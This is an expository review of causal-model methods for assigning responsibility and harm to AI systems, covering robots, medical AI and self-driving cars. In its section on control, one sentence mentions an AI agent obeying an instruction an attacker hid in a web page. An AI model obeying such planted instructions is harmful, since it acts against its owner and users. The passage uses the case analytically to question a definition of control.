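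Beckers also proposes a degree of responsibility, different from Chockler and Halpern's. It is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times the increase in the probability of causing it. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. The first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that his partner would shoot, and the second thought there was a 95 per cent chance. Their degrees of responsibility are 0.9 + α and 0.05 + α, so the first is more responsible, because he had more reason to think that the death depended on him.

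The rule has a weakness when the probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose a marksman believes the prisoner has a 99.9 per cent chance of dying if he fires and a 100 per cent chance if he refuses, because a better shot would replace him. Firing makes the death slightly less likely, so the comparison of causes never applies, and under the rule he is not responsible for a death he chose to bring about. The developer of a harmful trading program could use the same defence by showing that a competitor's program would have been slightly more likely to cause the same damage. Treating nearly equal probabilities as equal would avoid this, but someone would have to set the threshold.

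### Does a program control what it does?

Philosophers disagree about what control requires, and Beckers avoids the dispute by assuming that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. This assumption is practical because it separates decisions from breakdowns. If a car's program commands full braking and a brake line bursts, the program did not control the car's failure to slow down, and an engineer can confirm this from the log.

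But "correct operation" can mean either that the computer executed its instructions as written or that the program did what its designers specified. On the first reading, a neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle has operated correctly, so the system controlled the mistake. Uber's software also controlled its one-second pause before emergency braking, although nothing in the program allowed it to skip the pause. On the second reading, the misclassification was not correct operation, so the system is not responsible for the kind of error that investigators most want to examine.

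Beckers needs the broader meaning, which makes control very easy to establish. If an AI agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, its program has run as written, so by this test the agent had as much control as if its owner had given the order. Murray and Lombrozo found that people judge a human differently when a manipulator has bypassed that person's mental states.

Braham and van Hees require more, including, according to Dastani and Yazdanpanah, the ability to tell right from wrong. Beckers's assumption helps decide which of a system's actions to examine, but it cannot support the conclusion that the system deserves blame. Beckers does not draw that conclusion, and treats responsibility as a weaker notion that must be established before blame or praise.

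### A doctor, an AI system and 158 wrong diagnoses

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) apply these ideas to decisions that a human and an AI system share. The AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to the human. They calculate the blameworthiness of adopting this arrangement from how much it increases the probability of a wrong decision, compared with leaving every case to the human, and reduce the result to account for the time or money it saves.

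They then assign responsibility for individual errors. An error is *avoidable* if the human working alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* otherwise. They judge each party by the beliefs it ought to have held, on the principle that an AI system should always consider whether asking a human might help.

They tested the framework on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. No doctors took part. A stronger neural network, ResNet-18, played the doctor and a weaker one played the AI system. The stronger network alone had an F1 score of 0.896 (F1 combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of pneumonia cases found, and 1 is perfect). The combined system scored 0.831 and made 158 errors:

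| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible, according to Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI system and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human |

Qi and colleagues treat the fall of 0.065 in the F1 score as the degree of blameworthiness. Their own definition requires a difference between two probabilities of error, but an F1 score is not a probability of error. The categories also depend on how well the stronger network imitates a doctor. Two neural networks may fail on the same images for the same reasons, and a radiologist might have read some of the 83 "inevitable" images correctly.

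The ruling on those 83 errors is the most questionable part. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that flagging them would have had no causal effect and that holding the AI system responsible may seem counterintuitive. We can test the ruling by separating the AI system's diagnosis from its decision not to flag the image. Intervening to correct the diagnosis removes the error, so the wrong diagnosis is a but-for cause. The missing flag is not, because the stand-in doctor makes the same mistake when we intervene to flag the image. The ruling is therefore defensible for the AI system, which made the diagnosis, but not for the designer of the flagging, whose only contribution was the missing flag.

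The designer may still deserve blame for choosing an overconfident system, because one that flagged more images could have been expected beforehand to make fewer errors on average. But blame for the design does not make the designer responsible for these particular errors, a distinction that negligence law also draws. On this view, the designer shares responsibility for 73 errors instead of 156.

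The two flagged errors raise a similar problem. Qi and colleagues assign them to the human because the human made the final decision, although they describe inevitable errors as beyond the abilities of both parties. Under this rule, a doctor would be responsible for misreading an ambiguous image even if they had read it as carefully as anyone could.

### Nine factors

In 2022, Matija Franklin and colleagues proposed a broader framework with nine factors that bear on an autonomous agent's responsibility. Qi and colleagues list the factors and note that the framework has no explicit mathematical formulation. Most of them nevertheless have a counterpart in the formal models:

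| Factor | Question | Nearest counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Did the action cause the outcome? | A definition of actual cause |
| Role | What did the agent's position require? | The ranking of what is normal |
| Knowledge | What did the agent know? | The epistemic state |
| Objective foreseeability | Could a reasonable party have foreseen the outcome? | The probabilities the agent should have had |
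| Capability | What was the agent able to do? | The range of the action variable |
| Intent | Did the agent aim at the outcome? | Fixing the outcome and comparing actions |
| Desire | Did the agent want the outcome? | The utility function |
| Autonomy | How far did others determine the action? | The arrows into the action variable |
| Character | How does the agent usually behave? | None in a model of one event |

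The nine factors overlap. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner calculate intent from an agent's desires and beliefs, so an investigator who added up scores for all nine would count some evidence twice.

Franklin discusses several of the factors in a review of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Character may apply less to an AI system than to the people who develop and use it. Capability might mean holding each party to a higher standard at what it does best. An AI system would then get more of the blame for slow reactions or poor pattern recognition, and less for misunderstanding cause and effect. This is a sensible starting point for designers dividing tasks between a human and a machine, though they need current knowledge of what the machine does best.

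### Harm and the default

Causing a bad outcome is not always the same as harming someone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a definition that gives each outcome a utility for the person affected and also sets a *default* utility. An event harms the person if it meets two conditions:

1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The event, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome and not a better one.

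The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them, even when the causes and utilities are the same. A diner who does not tip leaves the waiter worse off than if she had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is plausibly that the waiter gets one, so the diner harms him. In much of Europe, the default is plausibly no tip, so the diner only fails to benefit him.

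In one of their examples, a self-driving car on a motorway detects a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Its designers assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, though less badly than if the car had hit the other vehicle. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle.

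Suppose the car's only options were to hit the fence or do nothing. The car did not in fact hit the stationary vehicle, and Halpern's definition of cause lets us hold that fact fixed. With it fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence. If the default is that he is unhurt, the car harmed him. But doing nothing would actually have led to the worse collision, so Beckers and colleagues say that the car did not *strictly* harm him. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

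Bob says that with a warning he could have steered round the vehicle and back into his lane. If we add an alert as a third option and believe him, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that the parties disagree about what Bob could have done with 8 seconds' warning, but it does not settle who is right. A driving simulator could provide evidence on that.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure harm by taking the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, and subtracting the actual utility. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the default were only that he survive with minor injuries, which has a utility of 0.5, his harm would be 0.

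The choice of comparison matters just as much for a system that recommends treatments. Suppose a disease kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 20 per cent of patients die, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson compare each treatment with no treatment, and conclude that Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered without it.

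Beckers and colleagues take a cure as the default and also compare the treatments with each other. Treatment 2 then harms all of the 20 per cent it kills. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived under Treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. Their strongest objection to the other approach is that it implies a hospital that treated no one would harm no one. But their 16 per cent figure is odd too, because it counts patients as harmed by a drug that had no effect on them. The figure makes sense only if "harm" includes choosing the wrong drug.

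Adding a condition of harm would limit responsibility to outcomes that hurt someone, and Beckers suggests building AI systems that try to avoid being responsible for harmful outcomes. Their designers would have to choose in advance the defaults against which harm is measured. When an AI system misses a tumour, for example, the patient's family may compare the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital may compare it with the best that its overall policy could have achieved.

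### Can an AI system be responsible?

An AI system can meet all three of Beckers's conditions. It can choose between actions, its choice can cause an injury, and its program can contain probabilities showing that another action would have been safer. Beckers designed the definition to require only a minimal kind of agency, so that it would apply to present-day systems and they could use it when making decisions.

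But very simple machines can meet the conditions as well. Suppose a controller at a level crossing estimates the chance of a collision if the barrier is up and if it is down. Because of a badly chosen setting, it leaves the barrier up even though it estimates that lowering it would make a collision less likely, and a train hits a car. The controller ran its program as written, caused the collision and had the relevant probabilities, so by Beckers's definition it was responsible. Yet nobody would resent the controller or expect an apology from it. The definition helps engineers identify a machine's decision that should have been different, but moral responsibility in the ordinary sense must require something more.

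In *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, Ulgen warns that because AI systems can cause harm but are not legal persons, they may disrupt the attribution of responsibility unless a human is always responsible during design, development and deployment. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that people are tempted to look for a human scapegoat because they cannot conventionally hold an artificial system responsible for its intentions.

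Qi and colleagues hold the AI system jointly responsible for 156 of the 158 wrong diagnoses. If a court divided compensation accordingly, the AI system's share would go unpaid, because it has no money. It would also be unfair to transfer the whole share automatically to the nearest person, who may have had no way of preventing the error. It would be better for an investigator to treat the AI system's decision as a link in the causal chain, and then apply the causal and epistemic conditions separately to each person who built, bought, deployed or supervised the system.

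A developer can know that releasing a system is risky without being able to predict a particular accident. This matters because the usual objection is that this account leaves a *responsibility gap*, since neither the developer nor the user could have predicted what a learning system would do. Suppose a company believes there is a 3 per cent chance that its delivery robots will injure somebody within a year if it releases them now, and a 1 per cent chance if it first runs more tests. With the cost of testing at 10 and N at 100, the company's blameworthiness for an injury is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. In principle this closes the gap, since the company is to blame for something it knew about. But the score is tiny because an injury was unlikely either way, so a court that required a high score would deny compensation to most victims of rare accidents.

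## How are systems that act over many steps, with chance involved, modelled?

A delivery robot makes thousands of small decisions on a single trip. Each decision affects what the robot senses next and how people and other machines react, and chance plays a part throughout. The accident models so far had only a few variables, most of which described a single moment. To model a whole trip, researchers convert a *decision process*, a description engineers already use to train such robots, into a structural causal model.

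### From a decision process to equations

A Markov decision process divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state and an agent acts, and the state and the action together determine how probable each next state is. In a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), several agents act and each may see only part of the world. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose bodyguard had to choose between the water and the wine, write such a process as four kinds of equation. For agent i at step t, with a different function g for each variable, they are:

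- State: `S(t) = g(S(t−1), A(t−1), U_S(t))`
- Observation: `O(t) = g(S(t), U_O(t))`
- Information state: `I_i(t) = g(I_i(t−1), A_i(t−1), O_i(t), U_I(t))`
- Action: `A_i(t) = g(I_i(t), U_A(t))`

S might be the positions of the robot and everyone near it, and O might be what each agent's sensors detect. The information state I is everything an agent bases its decision on, such as its current order and what it remembers of the last few images. A without an agent's number means the actions of all the agents together. These variables are all endogenous, and each has its own exogenous noise term U for the effects of chance at that step, such as ice under a wheel, glare on a lens or a random draw inside a program. Once the noise is fixed, the equations have exactly one solution, which is the complete history of the trip.

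Separating O, I and A helps an investigator locate a failure. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the fault is in the observation. Uber's software detected Herzberg but discarded her earlier positions, which was a fault in the information state. If a robot tracks a pedestrian correctly but drives on anyway, the fault is in the action.

The models get large quickly. A model with two agents and 100 steps has 100 states and 200 each of observations, information states and actions, for a total of 700 endogenous variables. Triantafyllou and colleagues count only actions as possible causes, which shortens the search.

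### Running the trip again with the same luck

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, an investigator follows three steps:

1. Infer the noise. Work out from the log which noise values could have produced it, and how probable each is.
2. Change one action, by replacing its equation with the alternative.
3. Solve the equations again with the same noise.

Everything before the changed action stays the same. After it, the other agents choose by their own equations and may react differently because they see something different.

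The noise has to stay the same because the question is about one occasion. Someone who bet on heads and lost would certainly have won by betting on tails, since the coin landed tails. If we toss the coin again, the chance of winning is only a half. Similarly, simulating a slower robot with new noise shows how slower robots usually fare, which may be a poor guide to what would have happened in this crash.

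### What if the robot had gone slowly?

Inferring the noise raises a difficulty that more data cannot remove. Suppose a robot crashes on 60 per cent of trips if it goes fast over a crossing and on 30 per cent if it goes slowly. Today it went fast and crashed. These two rates do not determine the chance that going slowly would have avoided the crash.

The two crash rates do not determine the answer, because they leave open how the noise links the two speeds. One shared noise value might drive both cases. We draw a number between 0 and 1, and the robot crashes if it is fast and the number is below 0.6, or if it is slow and the number is below 0.3. Alternatively, each speed might have its own independent noise. Or the two might be opposed as far as possible, so that a slow robot crashes only when the number is above 0.7. Each possibility divides 100 trips differently:

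| Noise | Crash at either speed | Crash only if fast | Crash only if slow | No crash at either speed | Chance that going slowly would have avoided today's crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30/60 = 0.5 |
| Independent | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 42/60 = 0.7 |
| Opposed | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60/60 = 1 |

In every row, fast robots crash on 60 trips and slow ones on 30. Even a million trips at each speed would not show which row is right, because no single trip is both fast and slow. Mixtures of these cases can produce any answer from 0.5 to 1, but none lower. The choice of row could decide a lawsuit, because a court that asks whether going slowly would *more likely than not* have prevented the crash would answer no with shared noise and yes with independent noise.

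Knowing how crashes happen can help where crash rates cannot. If the main danger is people stepping out in front of the robot, a slow robot should avoid every crash that a fast one avoids, so shared noise is a reasonable assumption. If the danger is cross traffic, a slower robot reaches the crossing a few seconds later and may collide with a van that the faster one would have missed, so some trips belong in the "only if slow" column.

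Better still, the log may record the events that the noise represented. Suppose it shows that the pedestrian stepped out 5 metres ahead of the robot, which needs 6 metres to stop at high speed and 3 at low speed. Then going slowly would have avoided the crash, and we can conclude this without any assumption about noise.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

When the log does not contain such details, researchers have to assume something about the noise. The most common assumption comes from *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019). Each possible outcome gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which has the shape of a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score happens. This method reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question,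 we keep random numbers that fit what happened, substitute the probabilities for the other action, and see which outcome now scores highest.

Oberst and Sontag justify this choice with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Roughly, the outcome should change from what happened to something else only if the alternative action makes that other outcome more likely relative to what happened. Suppose one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 per cent, and another with probabilities of 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The agent took the first action and got outcome 2.

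We could generate these outcomes by laying them end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, that stretch of the line belongs to outcome 3, so outcome 3 would have happened. This is odd, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If we use the order 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, outcome 4 would have happened, and its probability has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Counterfactual stability rules out the change to outcome 3 and allows the change to outcome 4. Gumbel-max models always satisfy this condition.

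With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies that a slow robot never crashes where a fast one would not, so a Gumbel-max model gives 0.5 for the robot. This implication is reasonable for the pedestrian who steps out but not for the cross traffic. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that although counterfactual stability matches many people's intuitions about causes, data cannot distinguish a Gumbel-max model from any other model with the same probabilities.

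The assumption is true of programs that make their random choices by adding Gumbel numbers to scores. An engineer who logs those numbers can re-run such a program's choices without inferring any noise, although the noise in the world outside it remains unknown.

A mistake in the rest of the model can do more damage than a wrong assumption about noise. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment program on records that left out blood glucose. The program scored higher than the simulated physicians on standard tests, although it was much worse. They then used a model to re-run each patient's treatment under the program. According to the model, 10 per cent of all the patients had died but would probably have survived under the program. One patient was discharged in all five re-runs, but the program would actually have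 stopped treatment while that patient's glucose was dangerously low, which it could not detect. Although the re-runs were wrong, the researchers used them to choose which records to read.

### Reporting a range

An investigator who does not want to rely on one assumption can report the full range of answers that fit the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives exact formulas for the lowest and highest of these answers. Calculating both is 4 to 251 times faster than calculating the single answer from a Gumbel-max model. For the robot, the range is 0.5 to 1.

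Over many steps, such ranges can widen until they are useless, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that seeing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual case, and that *not* seeing a possible outcome never makes it more likely. A slow robot that crashes on 30 per cent of trips must then have at least a 30 per cent chance of crashing on the day the fast one crashed. This rules out opposed noise and narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, and adding stability narrows it to 0.5 alone.

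Gumbel-max models can break the monotonicity condition. In one small example, a process that could have moved to any of three states moved to state 1. Lally and colleagues ask what would have happened from a different starting state, from which the process goes to state 2 with a probability of 0.6. The Gumbel-max model gives a counterfactual probability of 0.65 for state 2, even though the process could have reached that state on the actual occasion and did not. With no assumptions, the counterfactual probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with both assumptions it is exactly 0.6. The difference is small, but it shows that a carefully chosen model can have consequences its users did not intend.

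The crash rates may be estimates from a few hundred trips. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) combines this uncertainty with uncertainty about the noise. Suppose the crash rate is between 55 and 65 per cent for fast trips and between 25 and 35 per cent for slow ones. Even if we assume shared noise, the chance that going slowly would have avoided the crash ranges from (0.55 − 0.35)/0.55, or 36 per cent, to (0.65 − 0.25)/0.65, or 62 per cent. The paper's method looks for the fewest changes of action that would have led to a better result in every model that fits the data. This standard is demanding but suitable for telling an operator which decision went wrong.

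### Who lost the card game?

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the card game Goofspiel to study responsibility when agents keep reacting to events. In their version, two teams of two players each hold cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, the players see a prize card and each play one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. The researchers treat two of the players as agents and look for the actions that caused them not to win.

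The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-round game, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player matched each prize, and the game ended 0–0. The researchers' definition gives 19 combinations of causes and background conditions, each a minimal way in which the agents could have won. One agent could have won the game for the team by playing a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5 in the first round.

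Besides minimality, they require that the agent would have had the same information when choosing each action in a cause. A story about an assassin shows why. The assassin has two chances to poison a man's water, and always poisons it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, so he does nothing at the second. To save the man, we would have to prevent the poisoning both times. Under the but-for test, the cause of death is therefore the assassin's poisoning the water the first time together with his not poisoning it the second time, which is absurd.

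In games where the two agents took 12 actions between them, the but-for test violated the condition on information even more often than Halpern's definition did. In most games, the but-for test violated it for at least three actions. Halpern's definition also produced at least four non-minimal causes in most games. The but-for test never violates the minimality condition.

The researchers then corrected these violations and recalculated the agents' degrees of responsibility. In the game most affected under each method of assigning responsibility, the changes for the two agents added up to between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method. A typical change was smaller. Chockler and Halpern's degree was the most sensitive to corrections for information, but corrections for minimality changed it in only one of 250 games.

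Oddly, that degree also makes an assassin who would have tried again less responsible than one who would have given up after the first attempt. The first gets 1/2, because saving the man takes two changes, and the second gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose methods that do not count an agent's own background actions in its favour, so both assassins get 1. This is clearly better for machines, since a developer could otherwise lower a robot's responsibility by making it repeat its mistakes.

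They found the causes by checking every combination of up to four changes, which takes too long in bigger games. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries combinations of changes and spends more time on those that resemble earlier successes. Once a combination is known to change the result, the program skips every larger combination that contains it. In card games with ten cards per player, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. Checking every combination could take more than 10 billion steps for Euchre and 6 billion for Spades.

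Unknown noise remains a problem even with faster computation. The Goofspiel study assumed that the investigator knew every noise value. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic instead inferred the noise from the record of each game and averaged over ten samples, the degrees of responsibility were within 0.25 of the correct values in just over three-quarters of runs. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Gumbel-max models throughout, so the investigator knew what kind of noise to look for, which a real investigator would not know.

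### When one agent acts through another

Changing one agent's action may improve the outcome only because another agent reacts to the change. Suppose an AI system recommends treatment C for a patient with sepsis, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. If the system had recommended treatment E, the clinician would have distrusted the advice and given F, and the patient would have lived. Re-running the case with E recommended shows a large benefit, although the patient would not have received E.

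*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures the part of an effect that passes through a chosen agent. The method works out what the clinician would have done if the system had recommended E, then re-runs the case with those actions and the system's actual recommendations. In the re-run, the system recommends C, the clinician gives F and the patient lives, so the whole benefit passes through the clinician. The system's recommendation still made a difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that E was the better treatment.

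They tested this in a sepsis simulator with up to 20 rounds of treatment, in which a program played the clinician and overrode the AI system more often when its trust was low. They considered only alternative actions that would very probably have saved the patient or led to an early discharge. Even at a fairly high level of trust, nearly 40 per cent of the AI system's alternatives had an effect of more than 0.75 (out of 1) through the clinician alone. Real clinicians may react differently from the program, but the experiment shows that anyone relying on a simple re-run can credit one agent with another's good judgement.

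To calculate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the outcomes have an order and that a higher noise value never produces an outcome lower in that order. This is the same model as the earlier line from 0 to 1. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it gives outcome 3, which Gumbel-max models exclude. The assumption is natural for injuries, which range from mild to severe, but arbitrary for a choice between turning left and right. In another of their tests, using the wrong order led to significant errors. A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits an action's total effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the world. It then divides the first part among the agents.

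### Judging strategies instead of single events

Another approach is to analyse what agents had the power to prevent. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) describes how to turn a structural causal model into a game in which the agents' moves are interventions. A group of agents is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy in this game to prevent that outcome. This result connects accounts that base responsibility on causation with accounts that base it on ability. So far it covers only models without chance or loops.

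*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* includes chance, but models a game between agents instead of one recorded episode. In one example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and will collide unless at least one stops. Vehicle 1 fails to stop 20 per cent of the time when it brakes, and vehicle 2 fails 60 per cent of the time, but in this case neither vehicle brakes.

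To divide the responsibility, we calculate the chance of a crash when some vehicles keep to their actual strategy and the others do their best to prevent it:

| Vehicles that keep to not braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Vehicle 1 only | 0.6 |
| Vehicle 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value averages each vehicle's contribution over both orders. Vehicle 1 gets ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and vehicle 2 gets ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The total is 0.88, because a 12 per cent chance of a crash was unavoidable. Vehicle 1 is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping. Good brakes increase a vehicle's responsibility only if it fails to use them. If both vehicles brake and still slide into each other, each has a degree of responsibility of 0.

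These calculations need only the average probabilities, so they avoid the problem of unknown noise. But they assess strategies and cannot establish whether a different action would have prevented a particular crash, so they are more useful to a designer than to an accident investigator. The paper also provides a logical language in which a designer can state requirements, for example that a vehicle's degree of responsibility for a crash stays below 0.1, and a program can check them. The memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with the size of the model, although the check may take a long time. Designers can also use the framework to find strategies from which no vehicle would gain by departing, if each one weighs its travel time against its responsibility.

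### The policy as a variable

All these models take each agent's policy as given. The policy is the function g in the equation for actions, and it cannot be a cause because only endogenous variables can be causes. An investigator can therefore use these models to ask what would have happened if the robot had acted differently at step 40, but not what would have happened if the company had trained it differently.

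The remedy is to make the policy an endogenous variable, Π, with its own equation:

- `Π = Train(D, U_Π)`
- `A_i(t) = Π(I_i(t), U_A(t))`

D is the developer's choice, such as how heavily to penalise crashes during training. U_Π is the chance involved in training, such as the random numbers a neural network starts with. The graph now has arrows from D to Π and from Π to each of the robot's actions, so the developer's choice can be a cause of the crash alongside those actions.

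This can change the degrees of responsibility. Suppose the robot could have avoided the crash only by slowing down at three successive steps. Each of the three actions is then part of a joint cause, with a degree of 1/3. If a heavier penalty would have produced a robot that slowed down at all three steps, the developer's choice is a but-for cause with a degree of 1. A model without D would divide responsibility among the robot's three actions and assign none to the developer's choice.

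Training adds further uncertainty. Suppose 90 per cent of training runs with a light penalty produce a robot that goes fast over crossings, compared with 20 per cent of runs with a heavy penalty. The company chose the light penalty and got a fast robot, which crashed. The chance that the heavy penalty would have produced a slow robot is between 78 and 89 per cent, depending on how the same training noise would affect runs with each penalty. The chance that a slow robot would have avoided the crash is between 50 and 100 per cent. If the noise in training is independent of the noise on the road, the chance that the heavy penalty would have prevented the crash is between 39 and 89 per cent.

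A computer generates the noise in training, unlike the weather at the crossing. If the developer kept the starting numbers and the data, an engineer can train the robot again with only the penalty changed and see whether it goes fast or slowly. If training is exactly repeatable, which is hard to achieve on large computer clusters, this gives a yes or a no instead of the range of 78 to 89 per cent. Investigators can re-run the logs of language-model agents in a similar way.

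A modeller also has to specify whether a change comes before or after training. Suppose a city replaces the pavement with a more slippery surface. A robot trained on the new surface might learn to go slowly, but one trained earlier keeps its old policy and speed. The pavement therefore has an arrow to Π only if the robot trained on it. If the city changed the surface after the robots were in use, the model needs another variable for the company's decision not to retrain them. Without it, the model cannot identify that decision as a cause of a crash.

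## How are models built from simulators and agent logs, and how accurate are they?

People wrote most of the equations in the accident models so far by hand, after reading a report. That takes too long for a machine with hundreds of parts, and nobody can write a short formula for what a neural network will do. Engineers can instead get the equations from existing safety documents, from a simulator that runs the same scene many times, or from the logs of AI agents.

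### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works down to the failures that could produce it. Suppose the maker of a delivery robot draws one with a collision at the top. An AND gate connects the collision to two events: the robot fails to detect a pedestrian, and the remote supervisor does not stop the robot. An OR gate connects the detection failure to two basic failures, a dirty camera and a crashed detection program.

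Ibrahim, Pretschner and colleagues worked out how to convert such trees into structural causal models. Each basic failure becomes an endogenous variable that copies an exogenous one, and each gate becomes an equation. Let C be 1 if the camera is dirty, D be 1 if the program has crashed, and N be 1 if the supervisor does not stop the robot. Then:

- M = C ∨ D (the robot misses the pedestrian)
- H = M ∧ N (the robot hits the pedestrian)

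Engineers normally use a fault tree before an accident, to list the combinations of failures that would be enough to cause one and estimate how likely they are. After an accident, the causal model shows which failures caused it. If the camera was dirty and the program had crashed, the two are a joint cause of the collision, and the supervisor's inaction is a but-for cause.

Converting a fault tree into a causal model is easy to automate, but the model keeps every mistake and gap in the tree. A standard OR gate does not record which failure came first, so an investigator who suspects preemption has to add variables for the order. A tree also covers only the failures that its makers foresaw, and a tree of broken parts would leave out a design choice such as Uber's one-second pause. Engineers can test a gate by causing the failure deliberately, for example by covering the camera and checking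 whether the robot fails to detect a dummy. A tree is much harder to draw for a neural network that steers a car, because the car can crash without any part of the network breaking.

### Removing obstacles in a simulator

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* uses simulation runs to define the equation for the outcome in its obstacle model. To find the outcome for any combination of obstacles, the researchers put only those obstacles on the track and run the driving program.

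The researchers distinguish two kinds of explanation for a crash. A *sufficient explanation*, which an engineer needs to reproduce the crash, is a set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed. To prevent the crash, the engineer needs a *necessary explanation*, a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene stops the car from crashing in that way. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

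In the paper's example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they are a necessary explanation, although they would not cause the crash on an otherwise empty track.

A necessary explanation is a cause under Halpern's definition, with no other variables held fixed. An obstacle that forms a necessary explanation by itself is a but-for cause, and two obstacles that form one only together are a joint cause. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A sufficient explanation is closer to the NESS test.

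With 15 obstacles there are 32,768 combinations, too many to simulate for every crash. The researchers shorten the search as follows:

1. Remove 50 random sets of obstacles, one set at a time, and run the simulator after each removal.
2. Give each obstacle a rough degree of responsibility, based on the smallest set containing it whose removal changed the outcome.
3. Remove obstacles from the original scene in order, starting with the highest degree, until the outcome changes.
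4. Look for the smallest part of the removed set that is enough to change the outcome.

This procedure always finds a necessary explanation, as long as the car does not crash on an empty track. Poor estimates in the second step only make the search longer.

The researchers tested the method on 15 track designs in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes per design and 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They barred the search from removing the obstacle the car hit, since that answer is trivial. The guided search always needed fewer runs on average than checking sets in order of size, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one long, wide track with 15 obstacles, it cut the average from 161 runs to 52. On a short, narrow one with 19 obstacles, it cut the average from 3,169 to 2,305, and on MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, by only 16 runs out of 340.

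They then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash. Their program used a third of its 400 simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. The researchers compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, a program that learns from earlier successes and failures which scenes are safe.

In LiteRacer, the new method and random changes both succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the new one succeeded in most cases and had the highest success rate in every setting. On LiteRacer's wavy tracks, a search with the new method took 8 to 19 minutes, about as long as one with random changes, while DeCaF took 14 to 27 minutes.

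Random changes did so well in LiteRacer that avoiding the crash there must have been easy. The causal method's advantage was that it found smaller changes, from which an engineer can learn more about what went wrong. On the short, narrow, wavy track with 19 obstacles, the average distance between the original scene and the safe one was 0.42 for the causal method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes.

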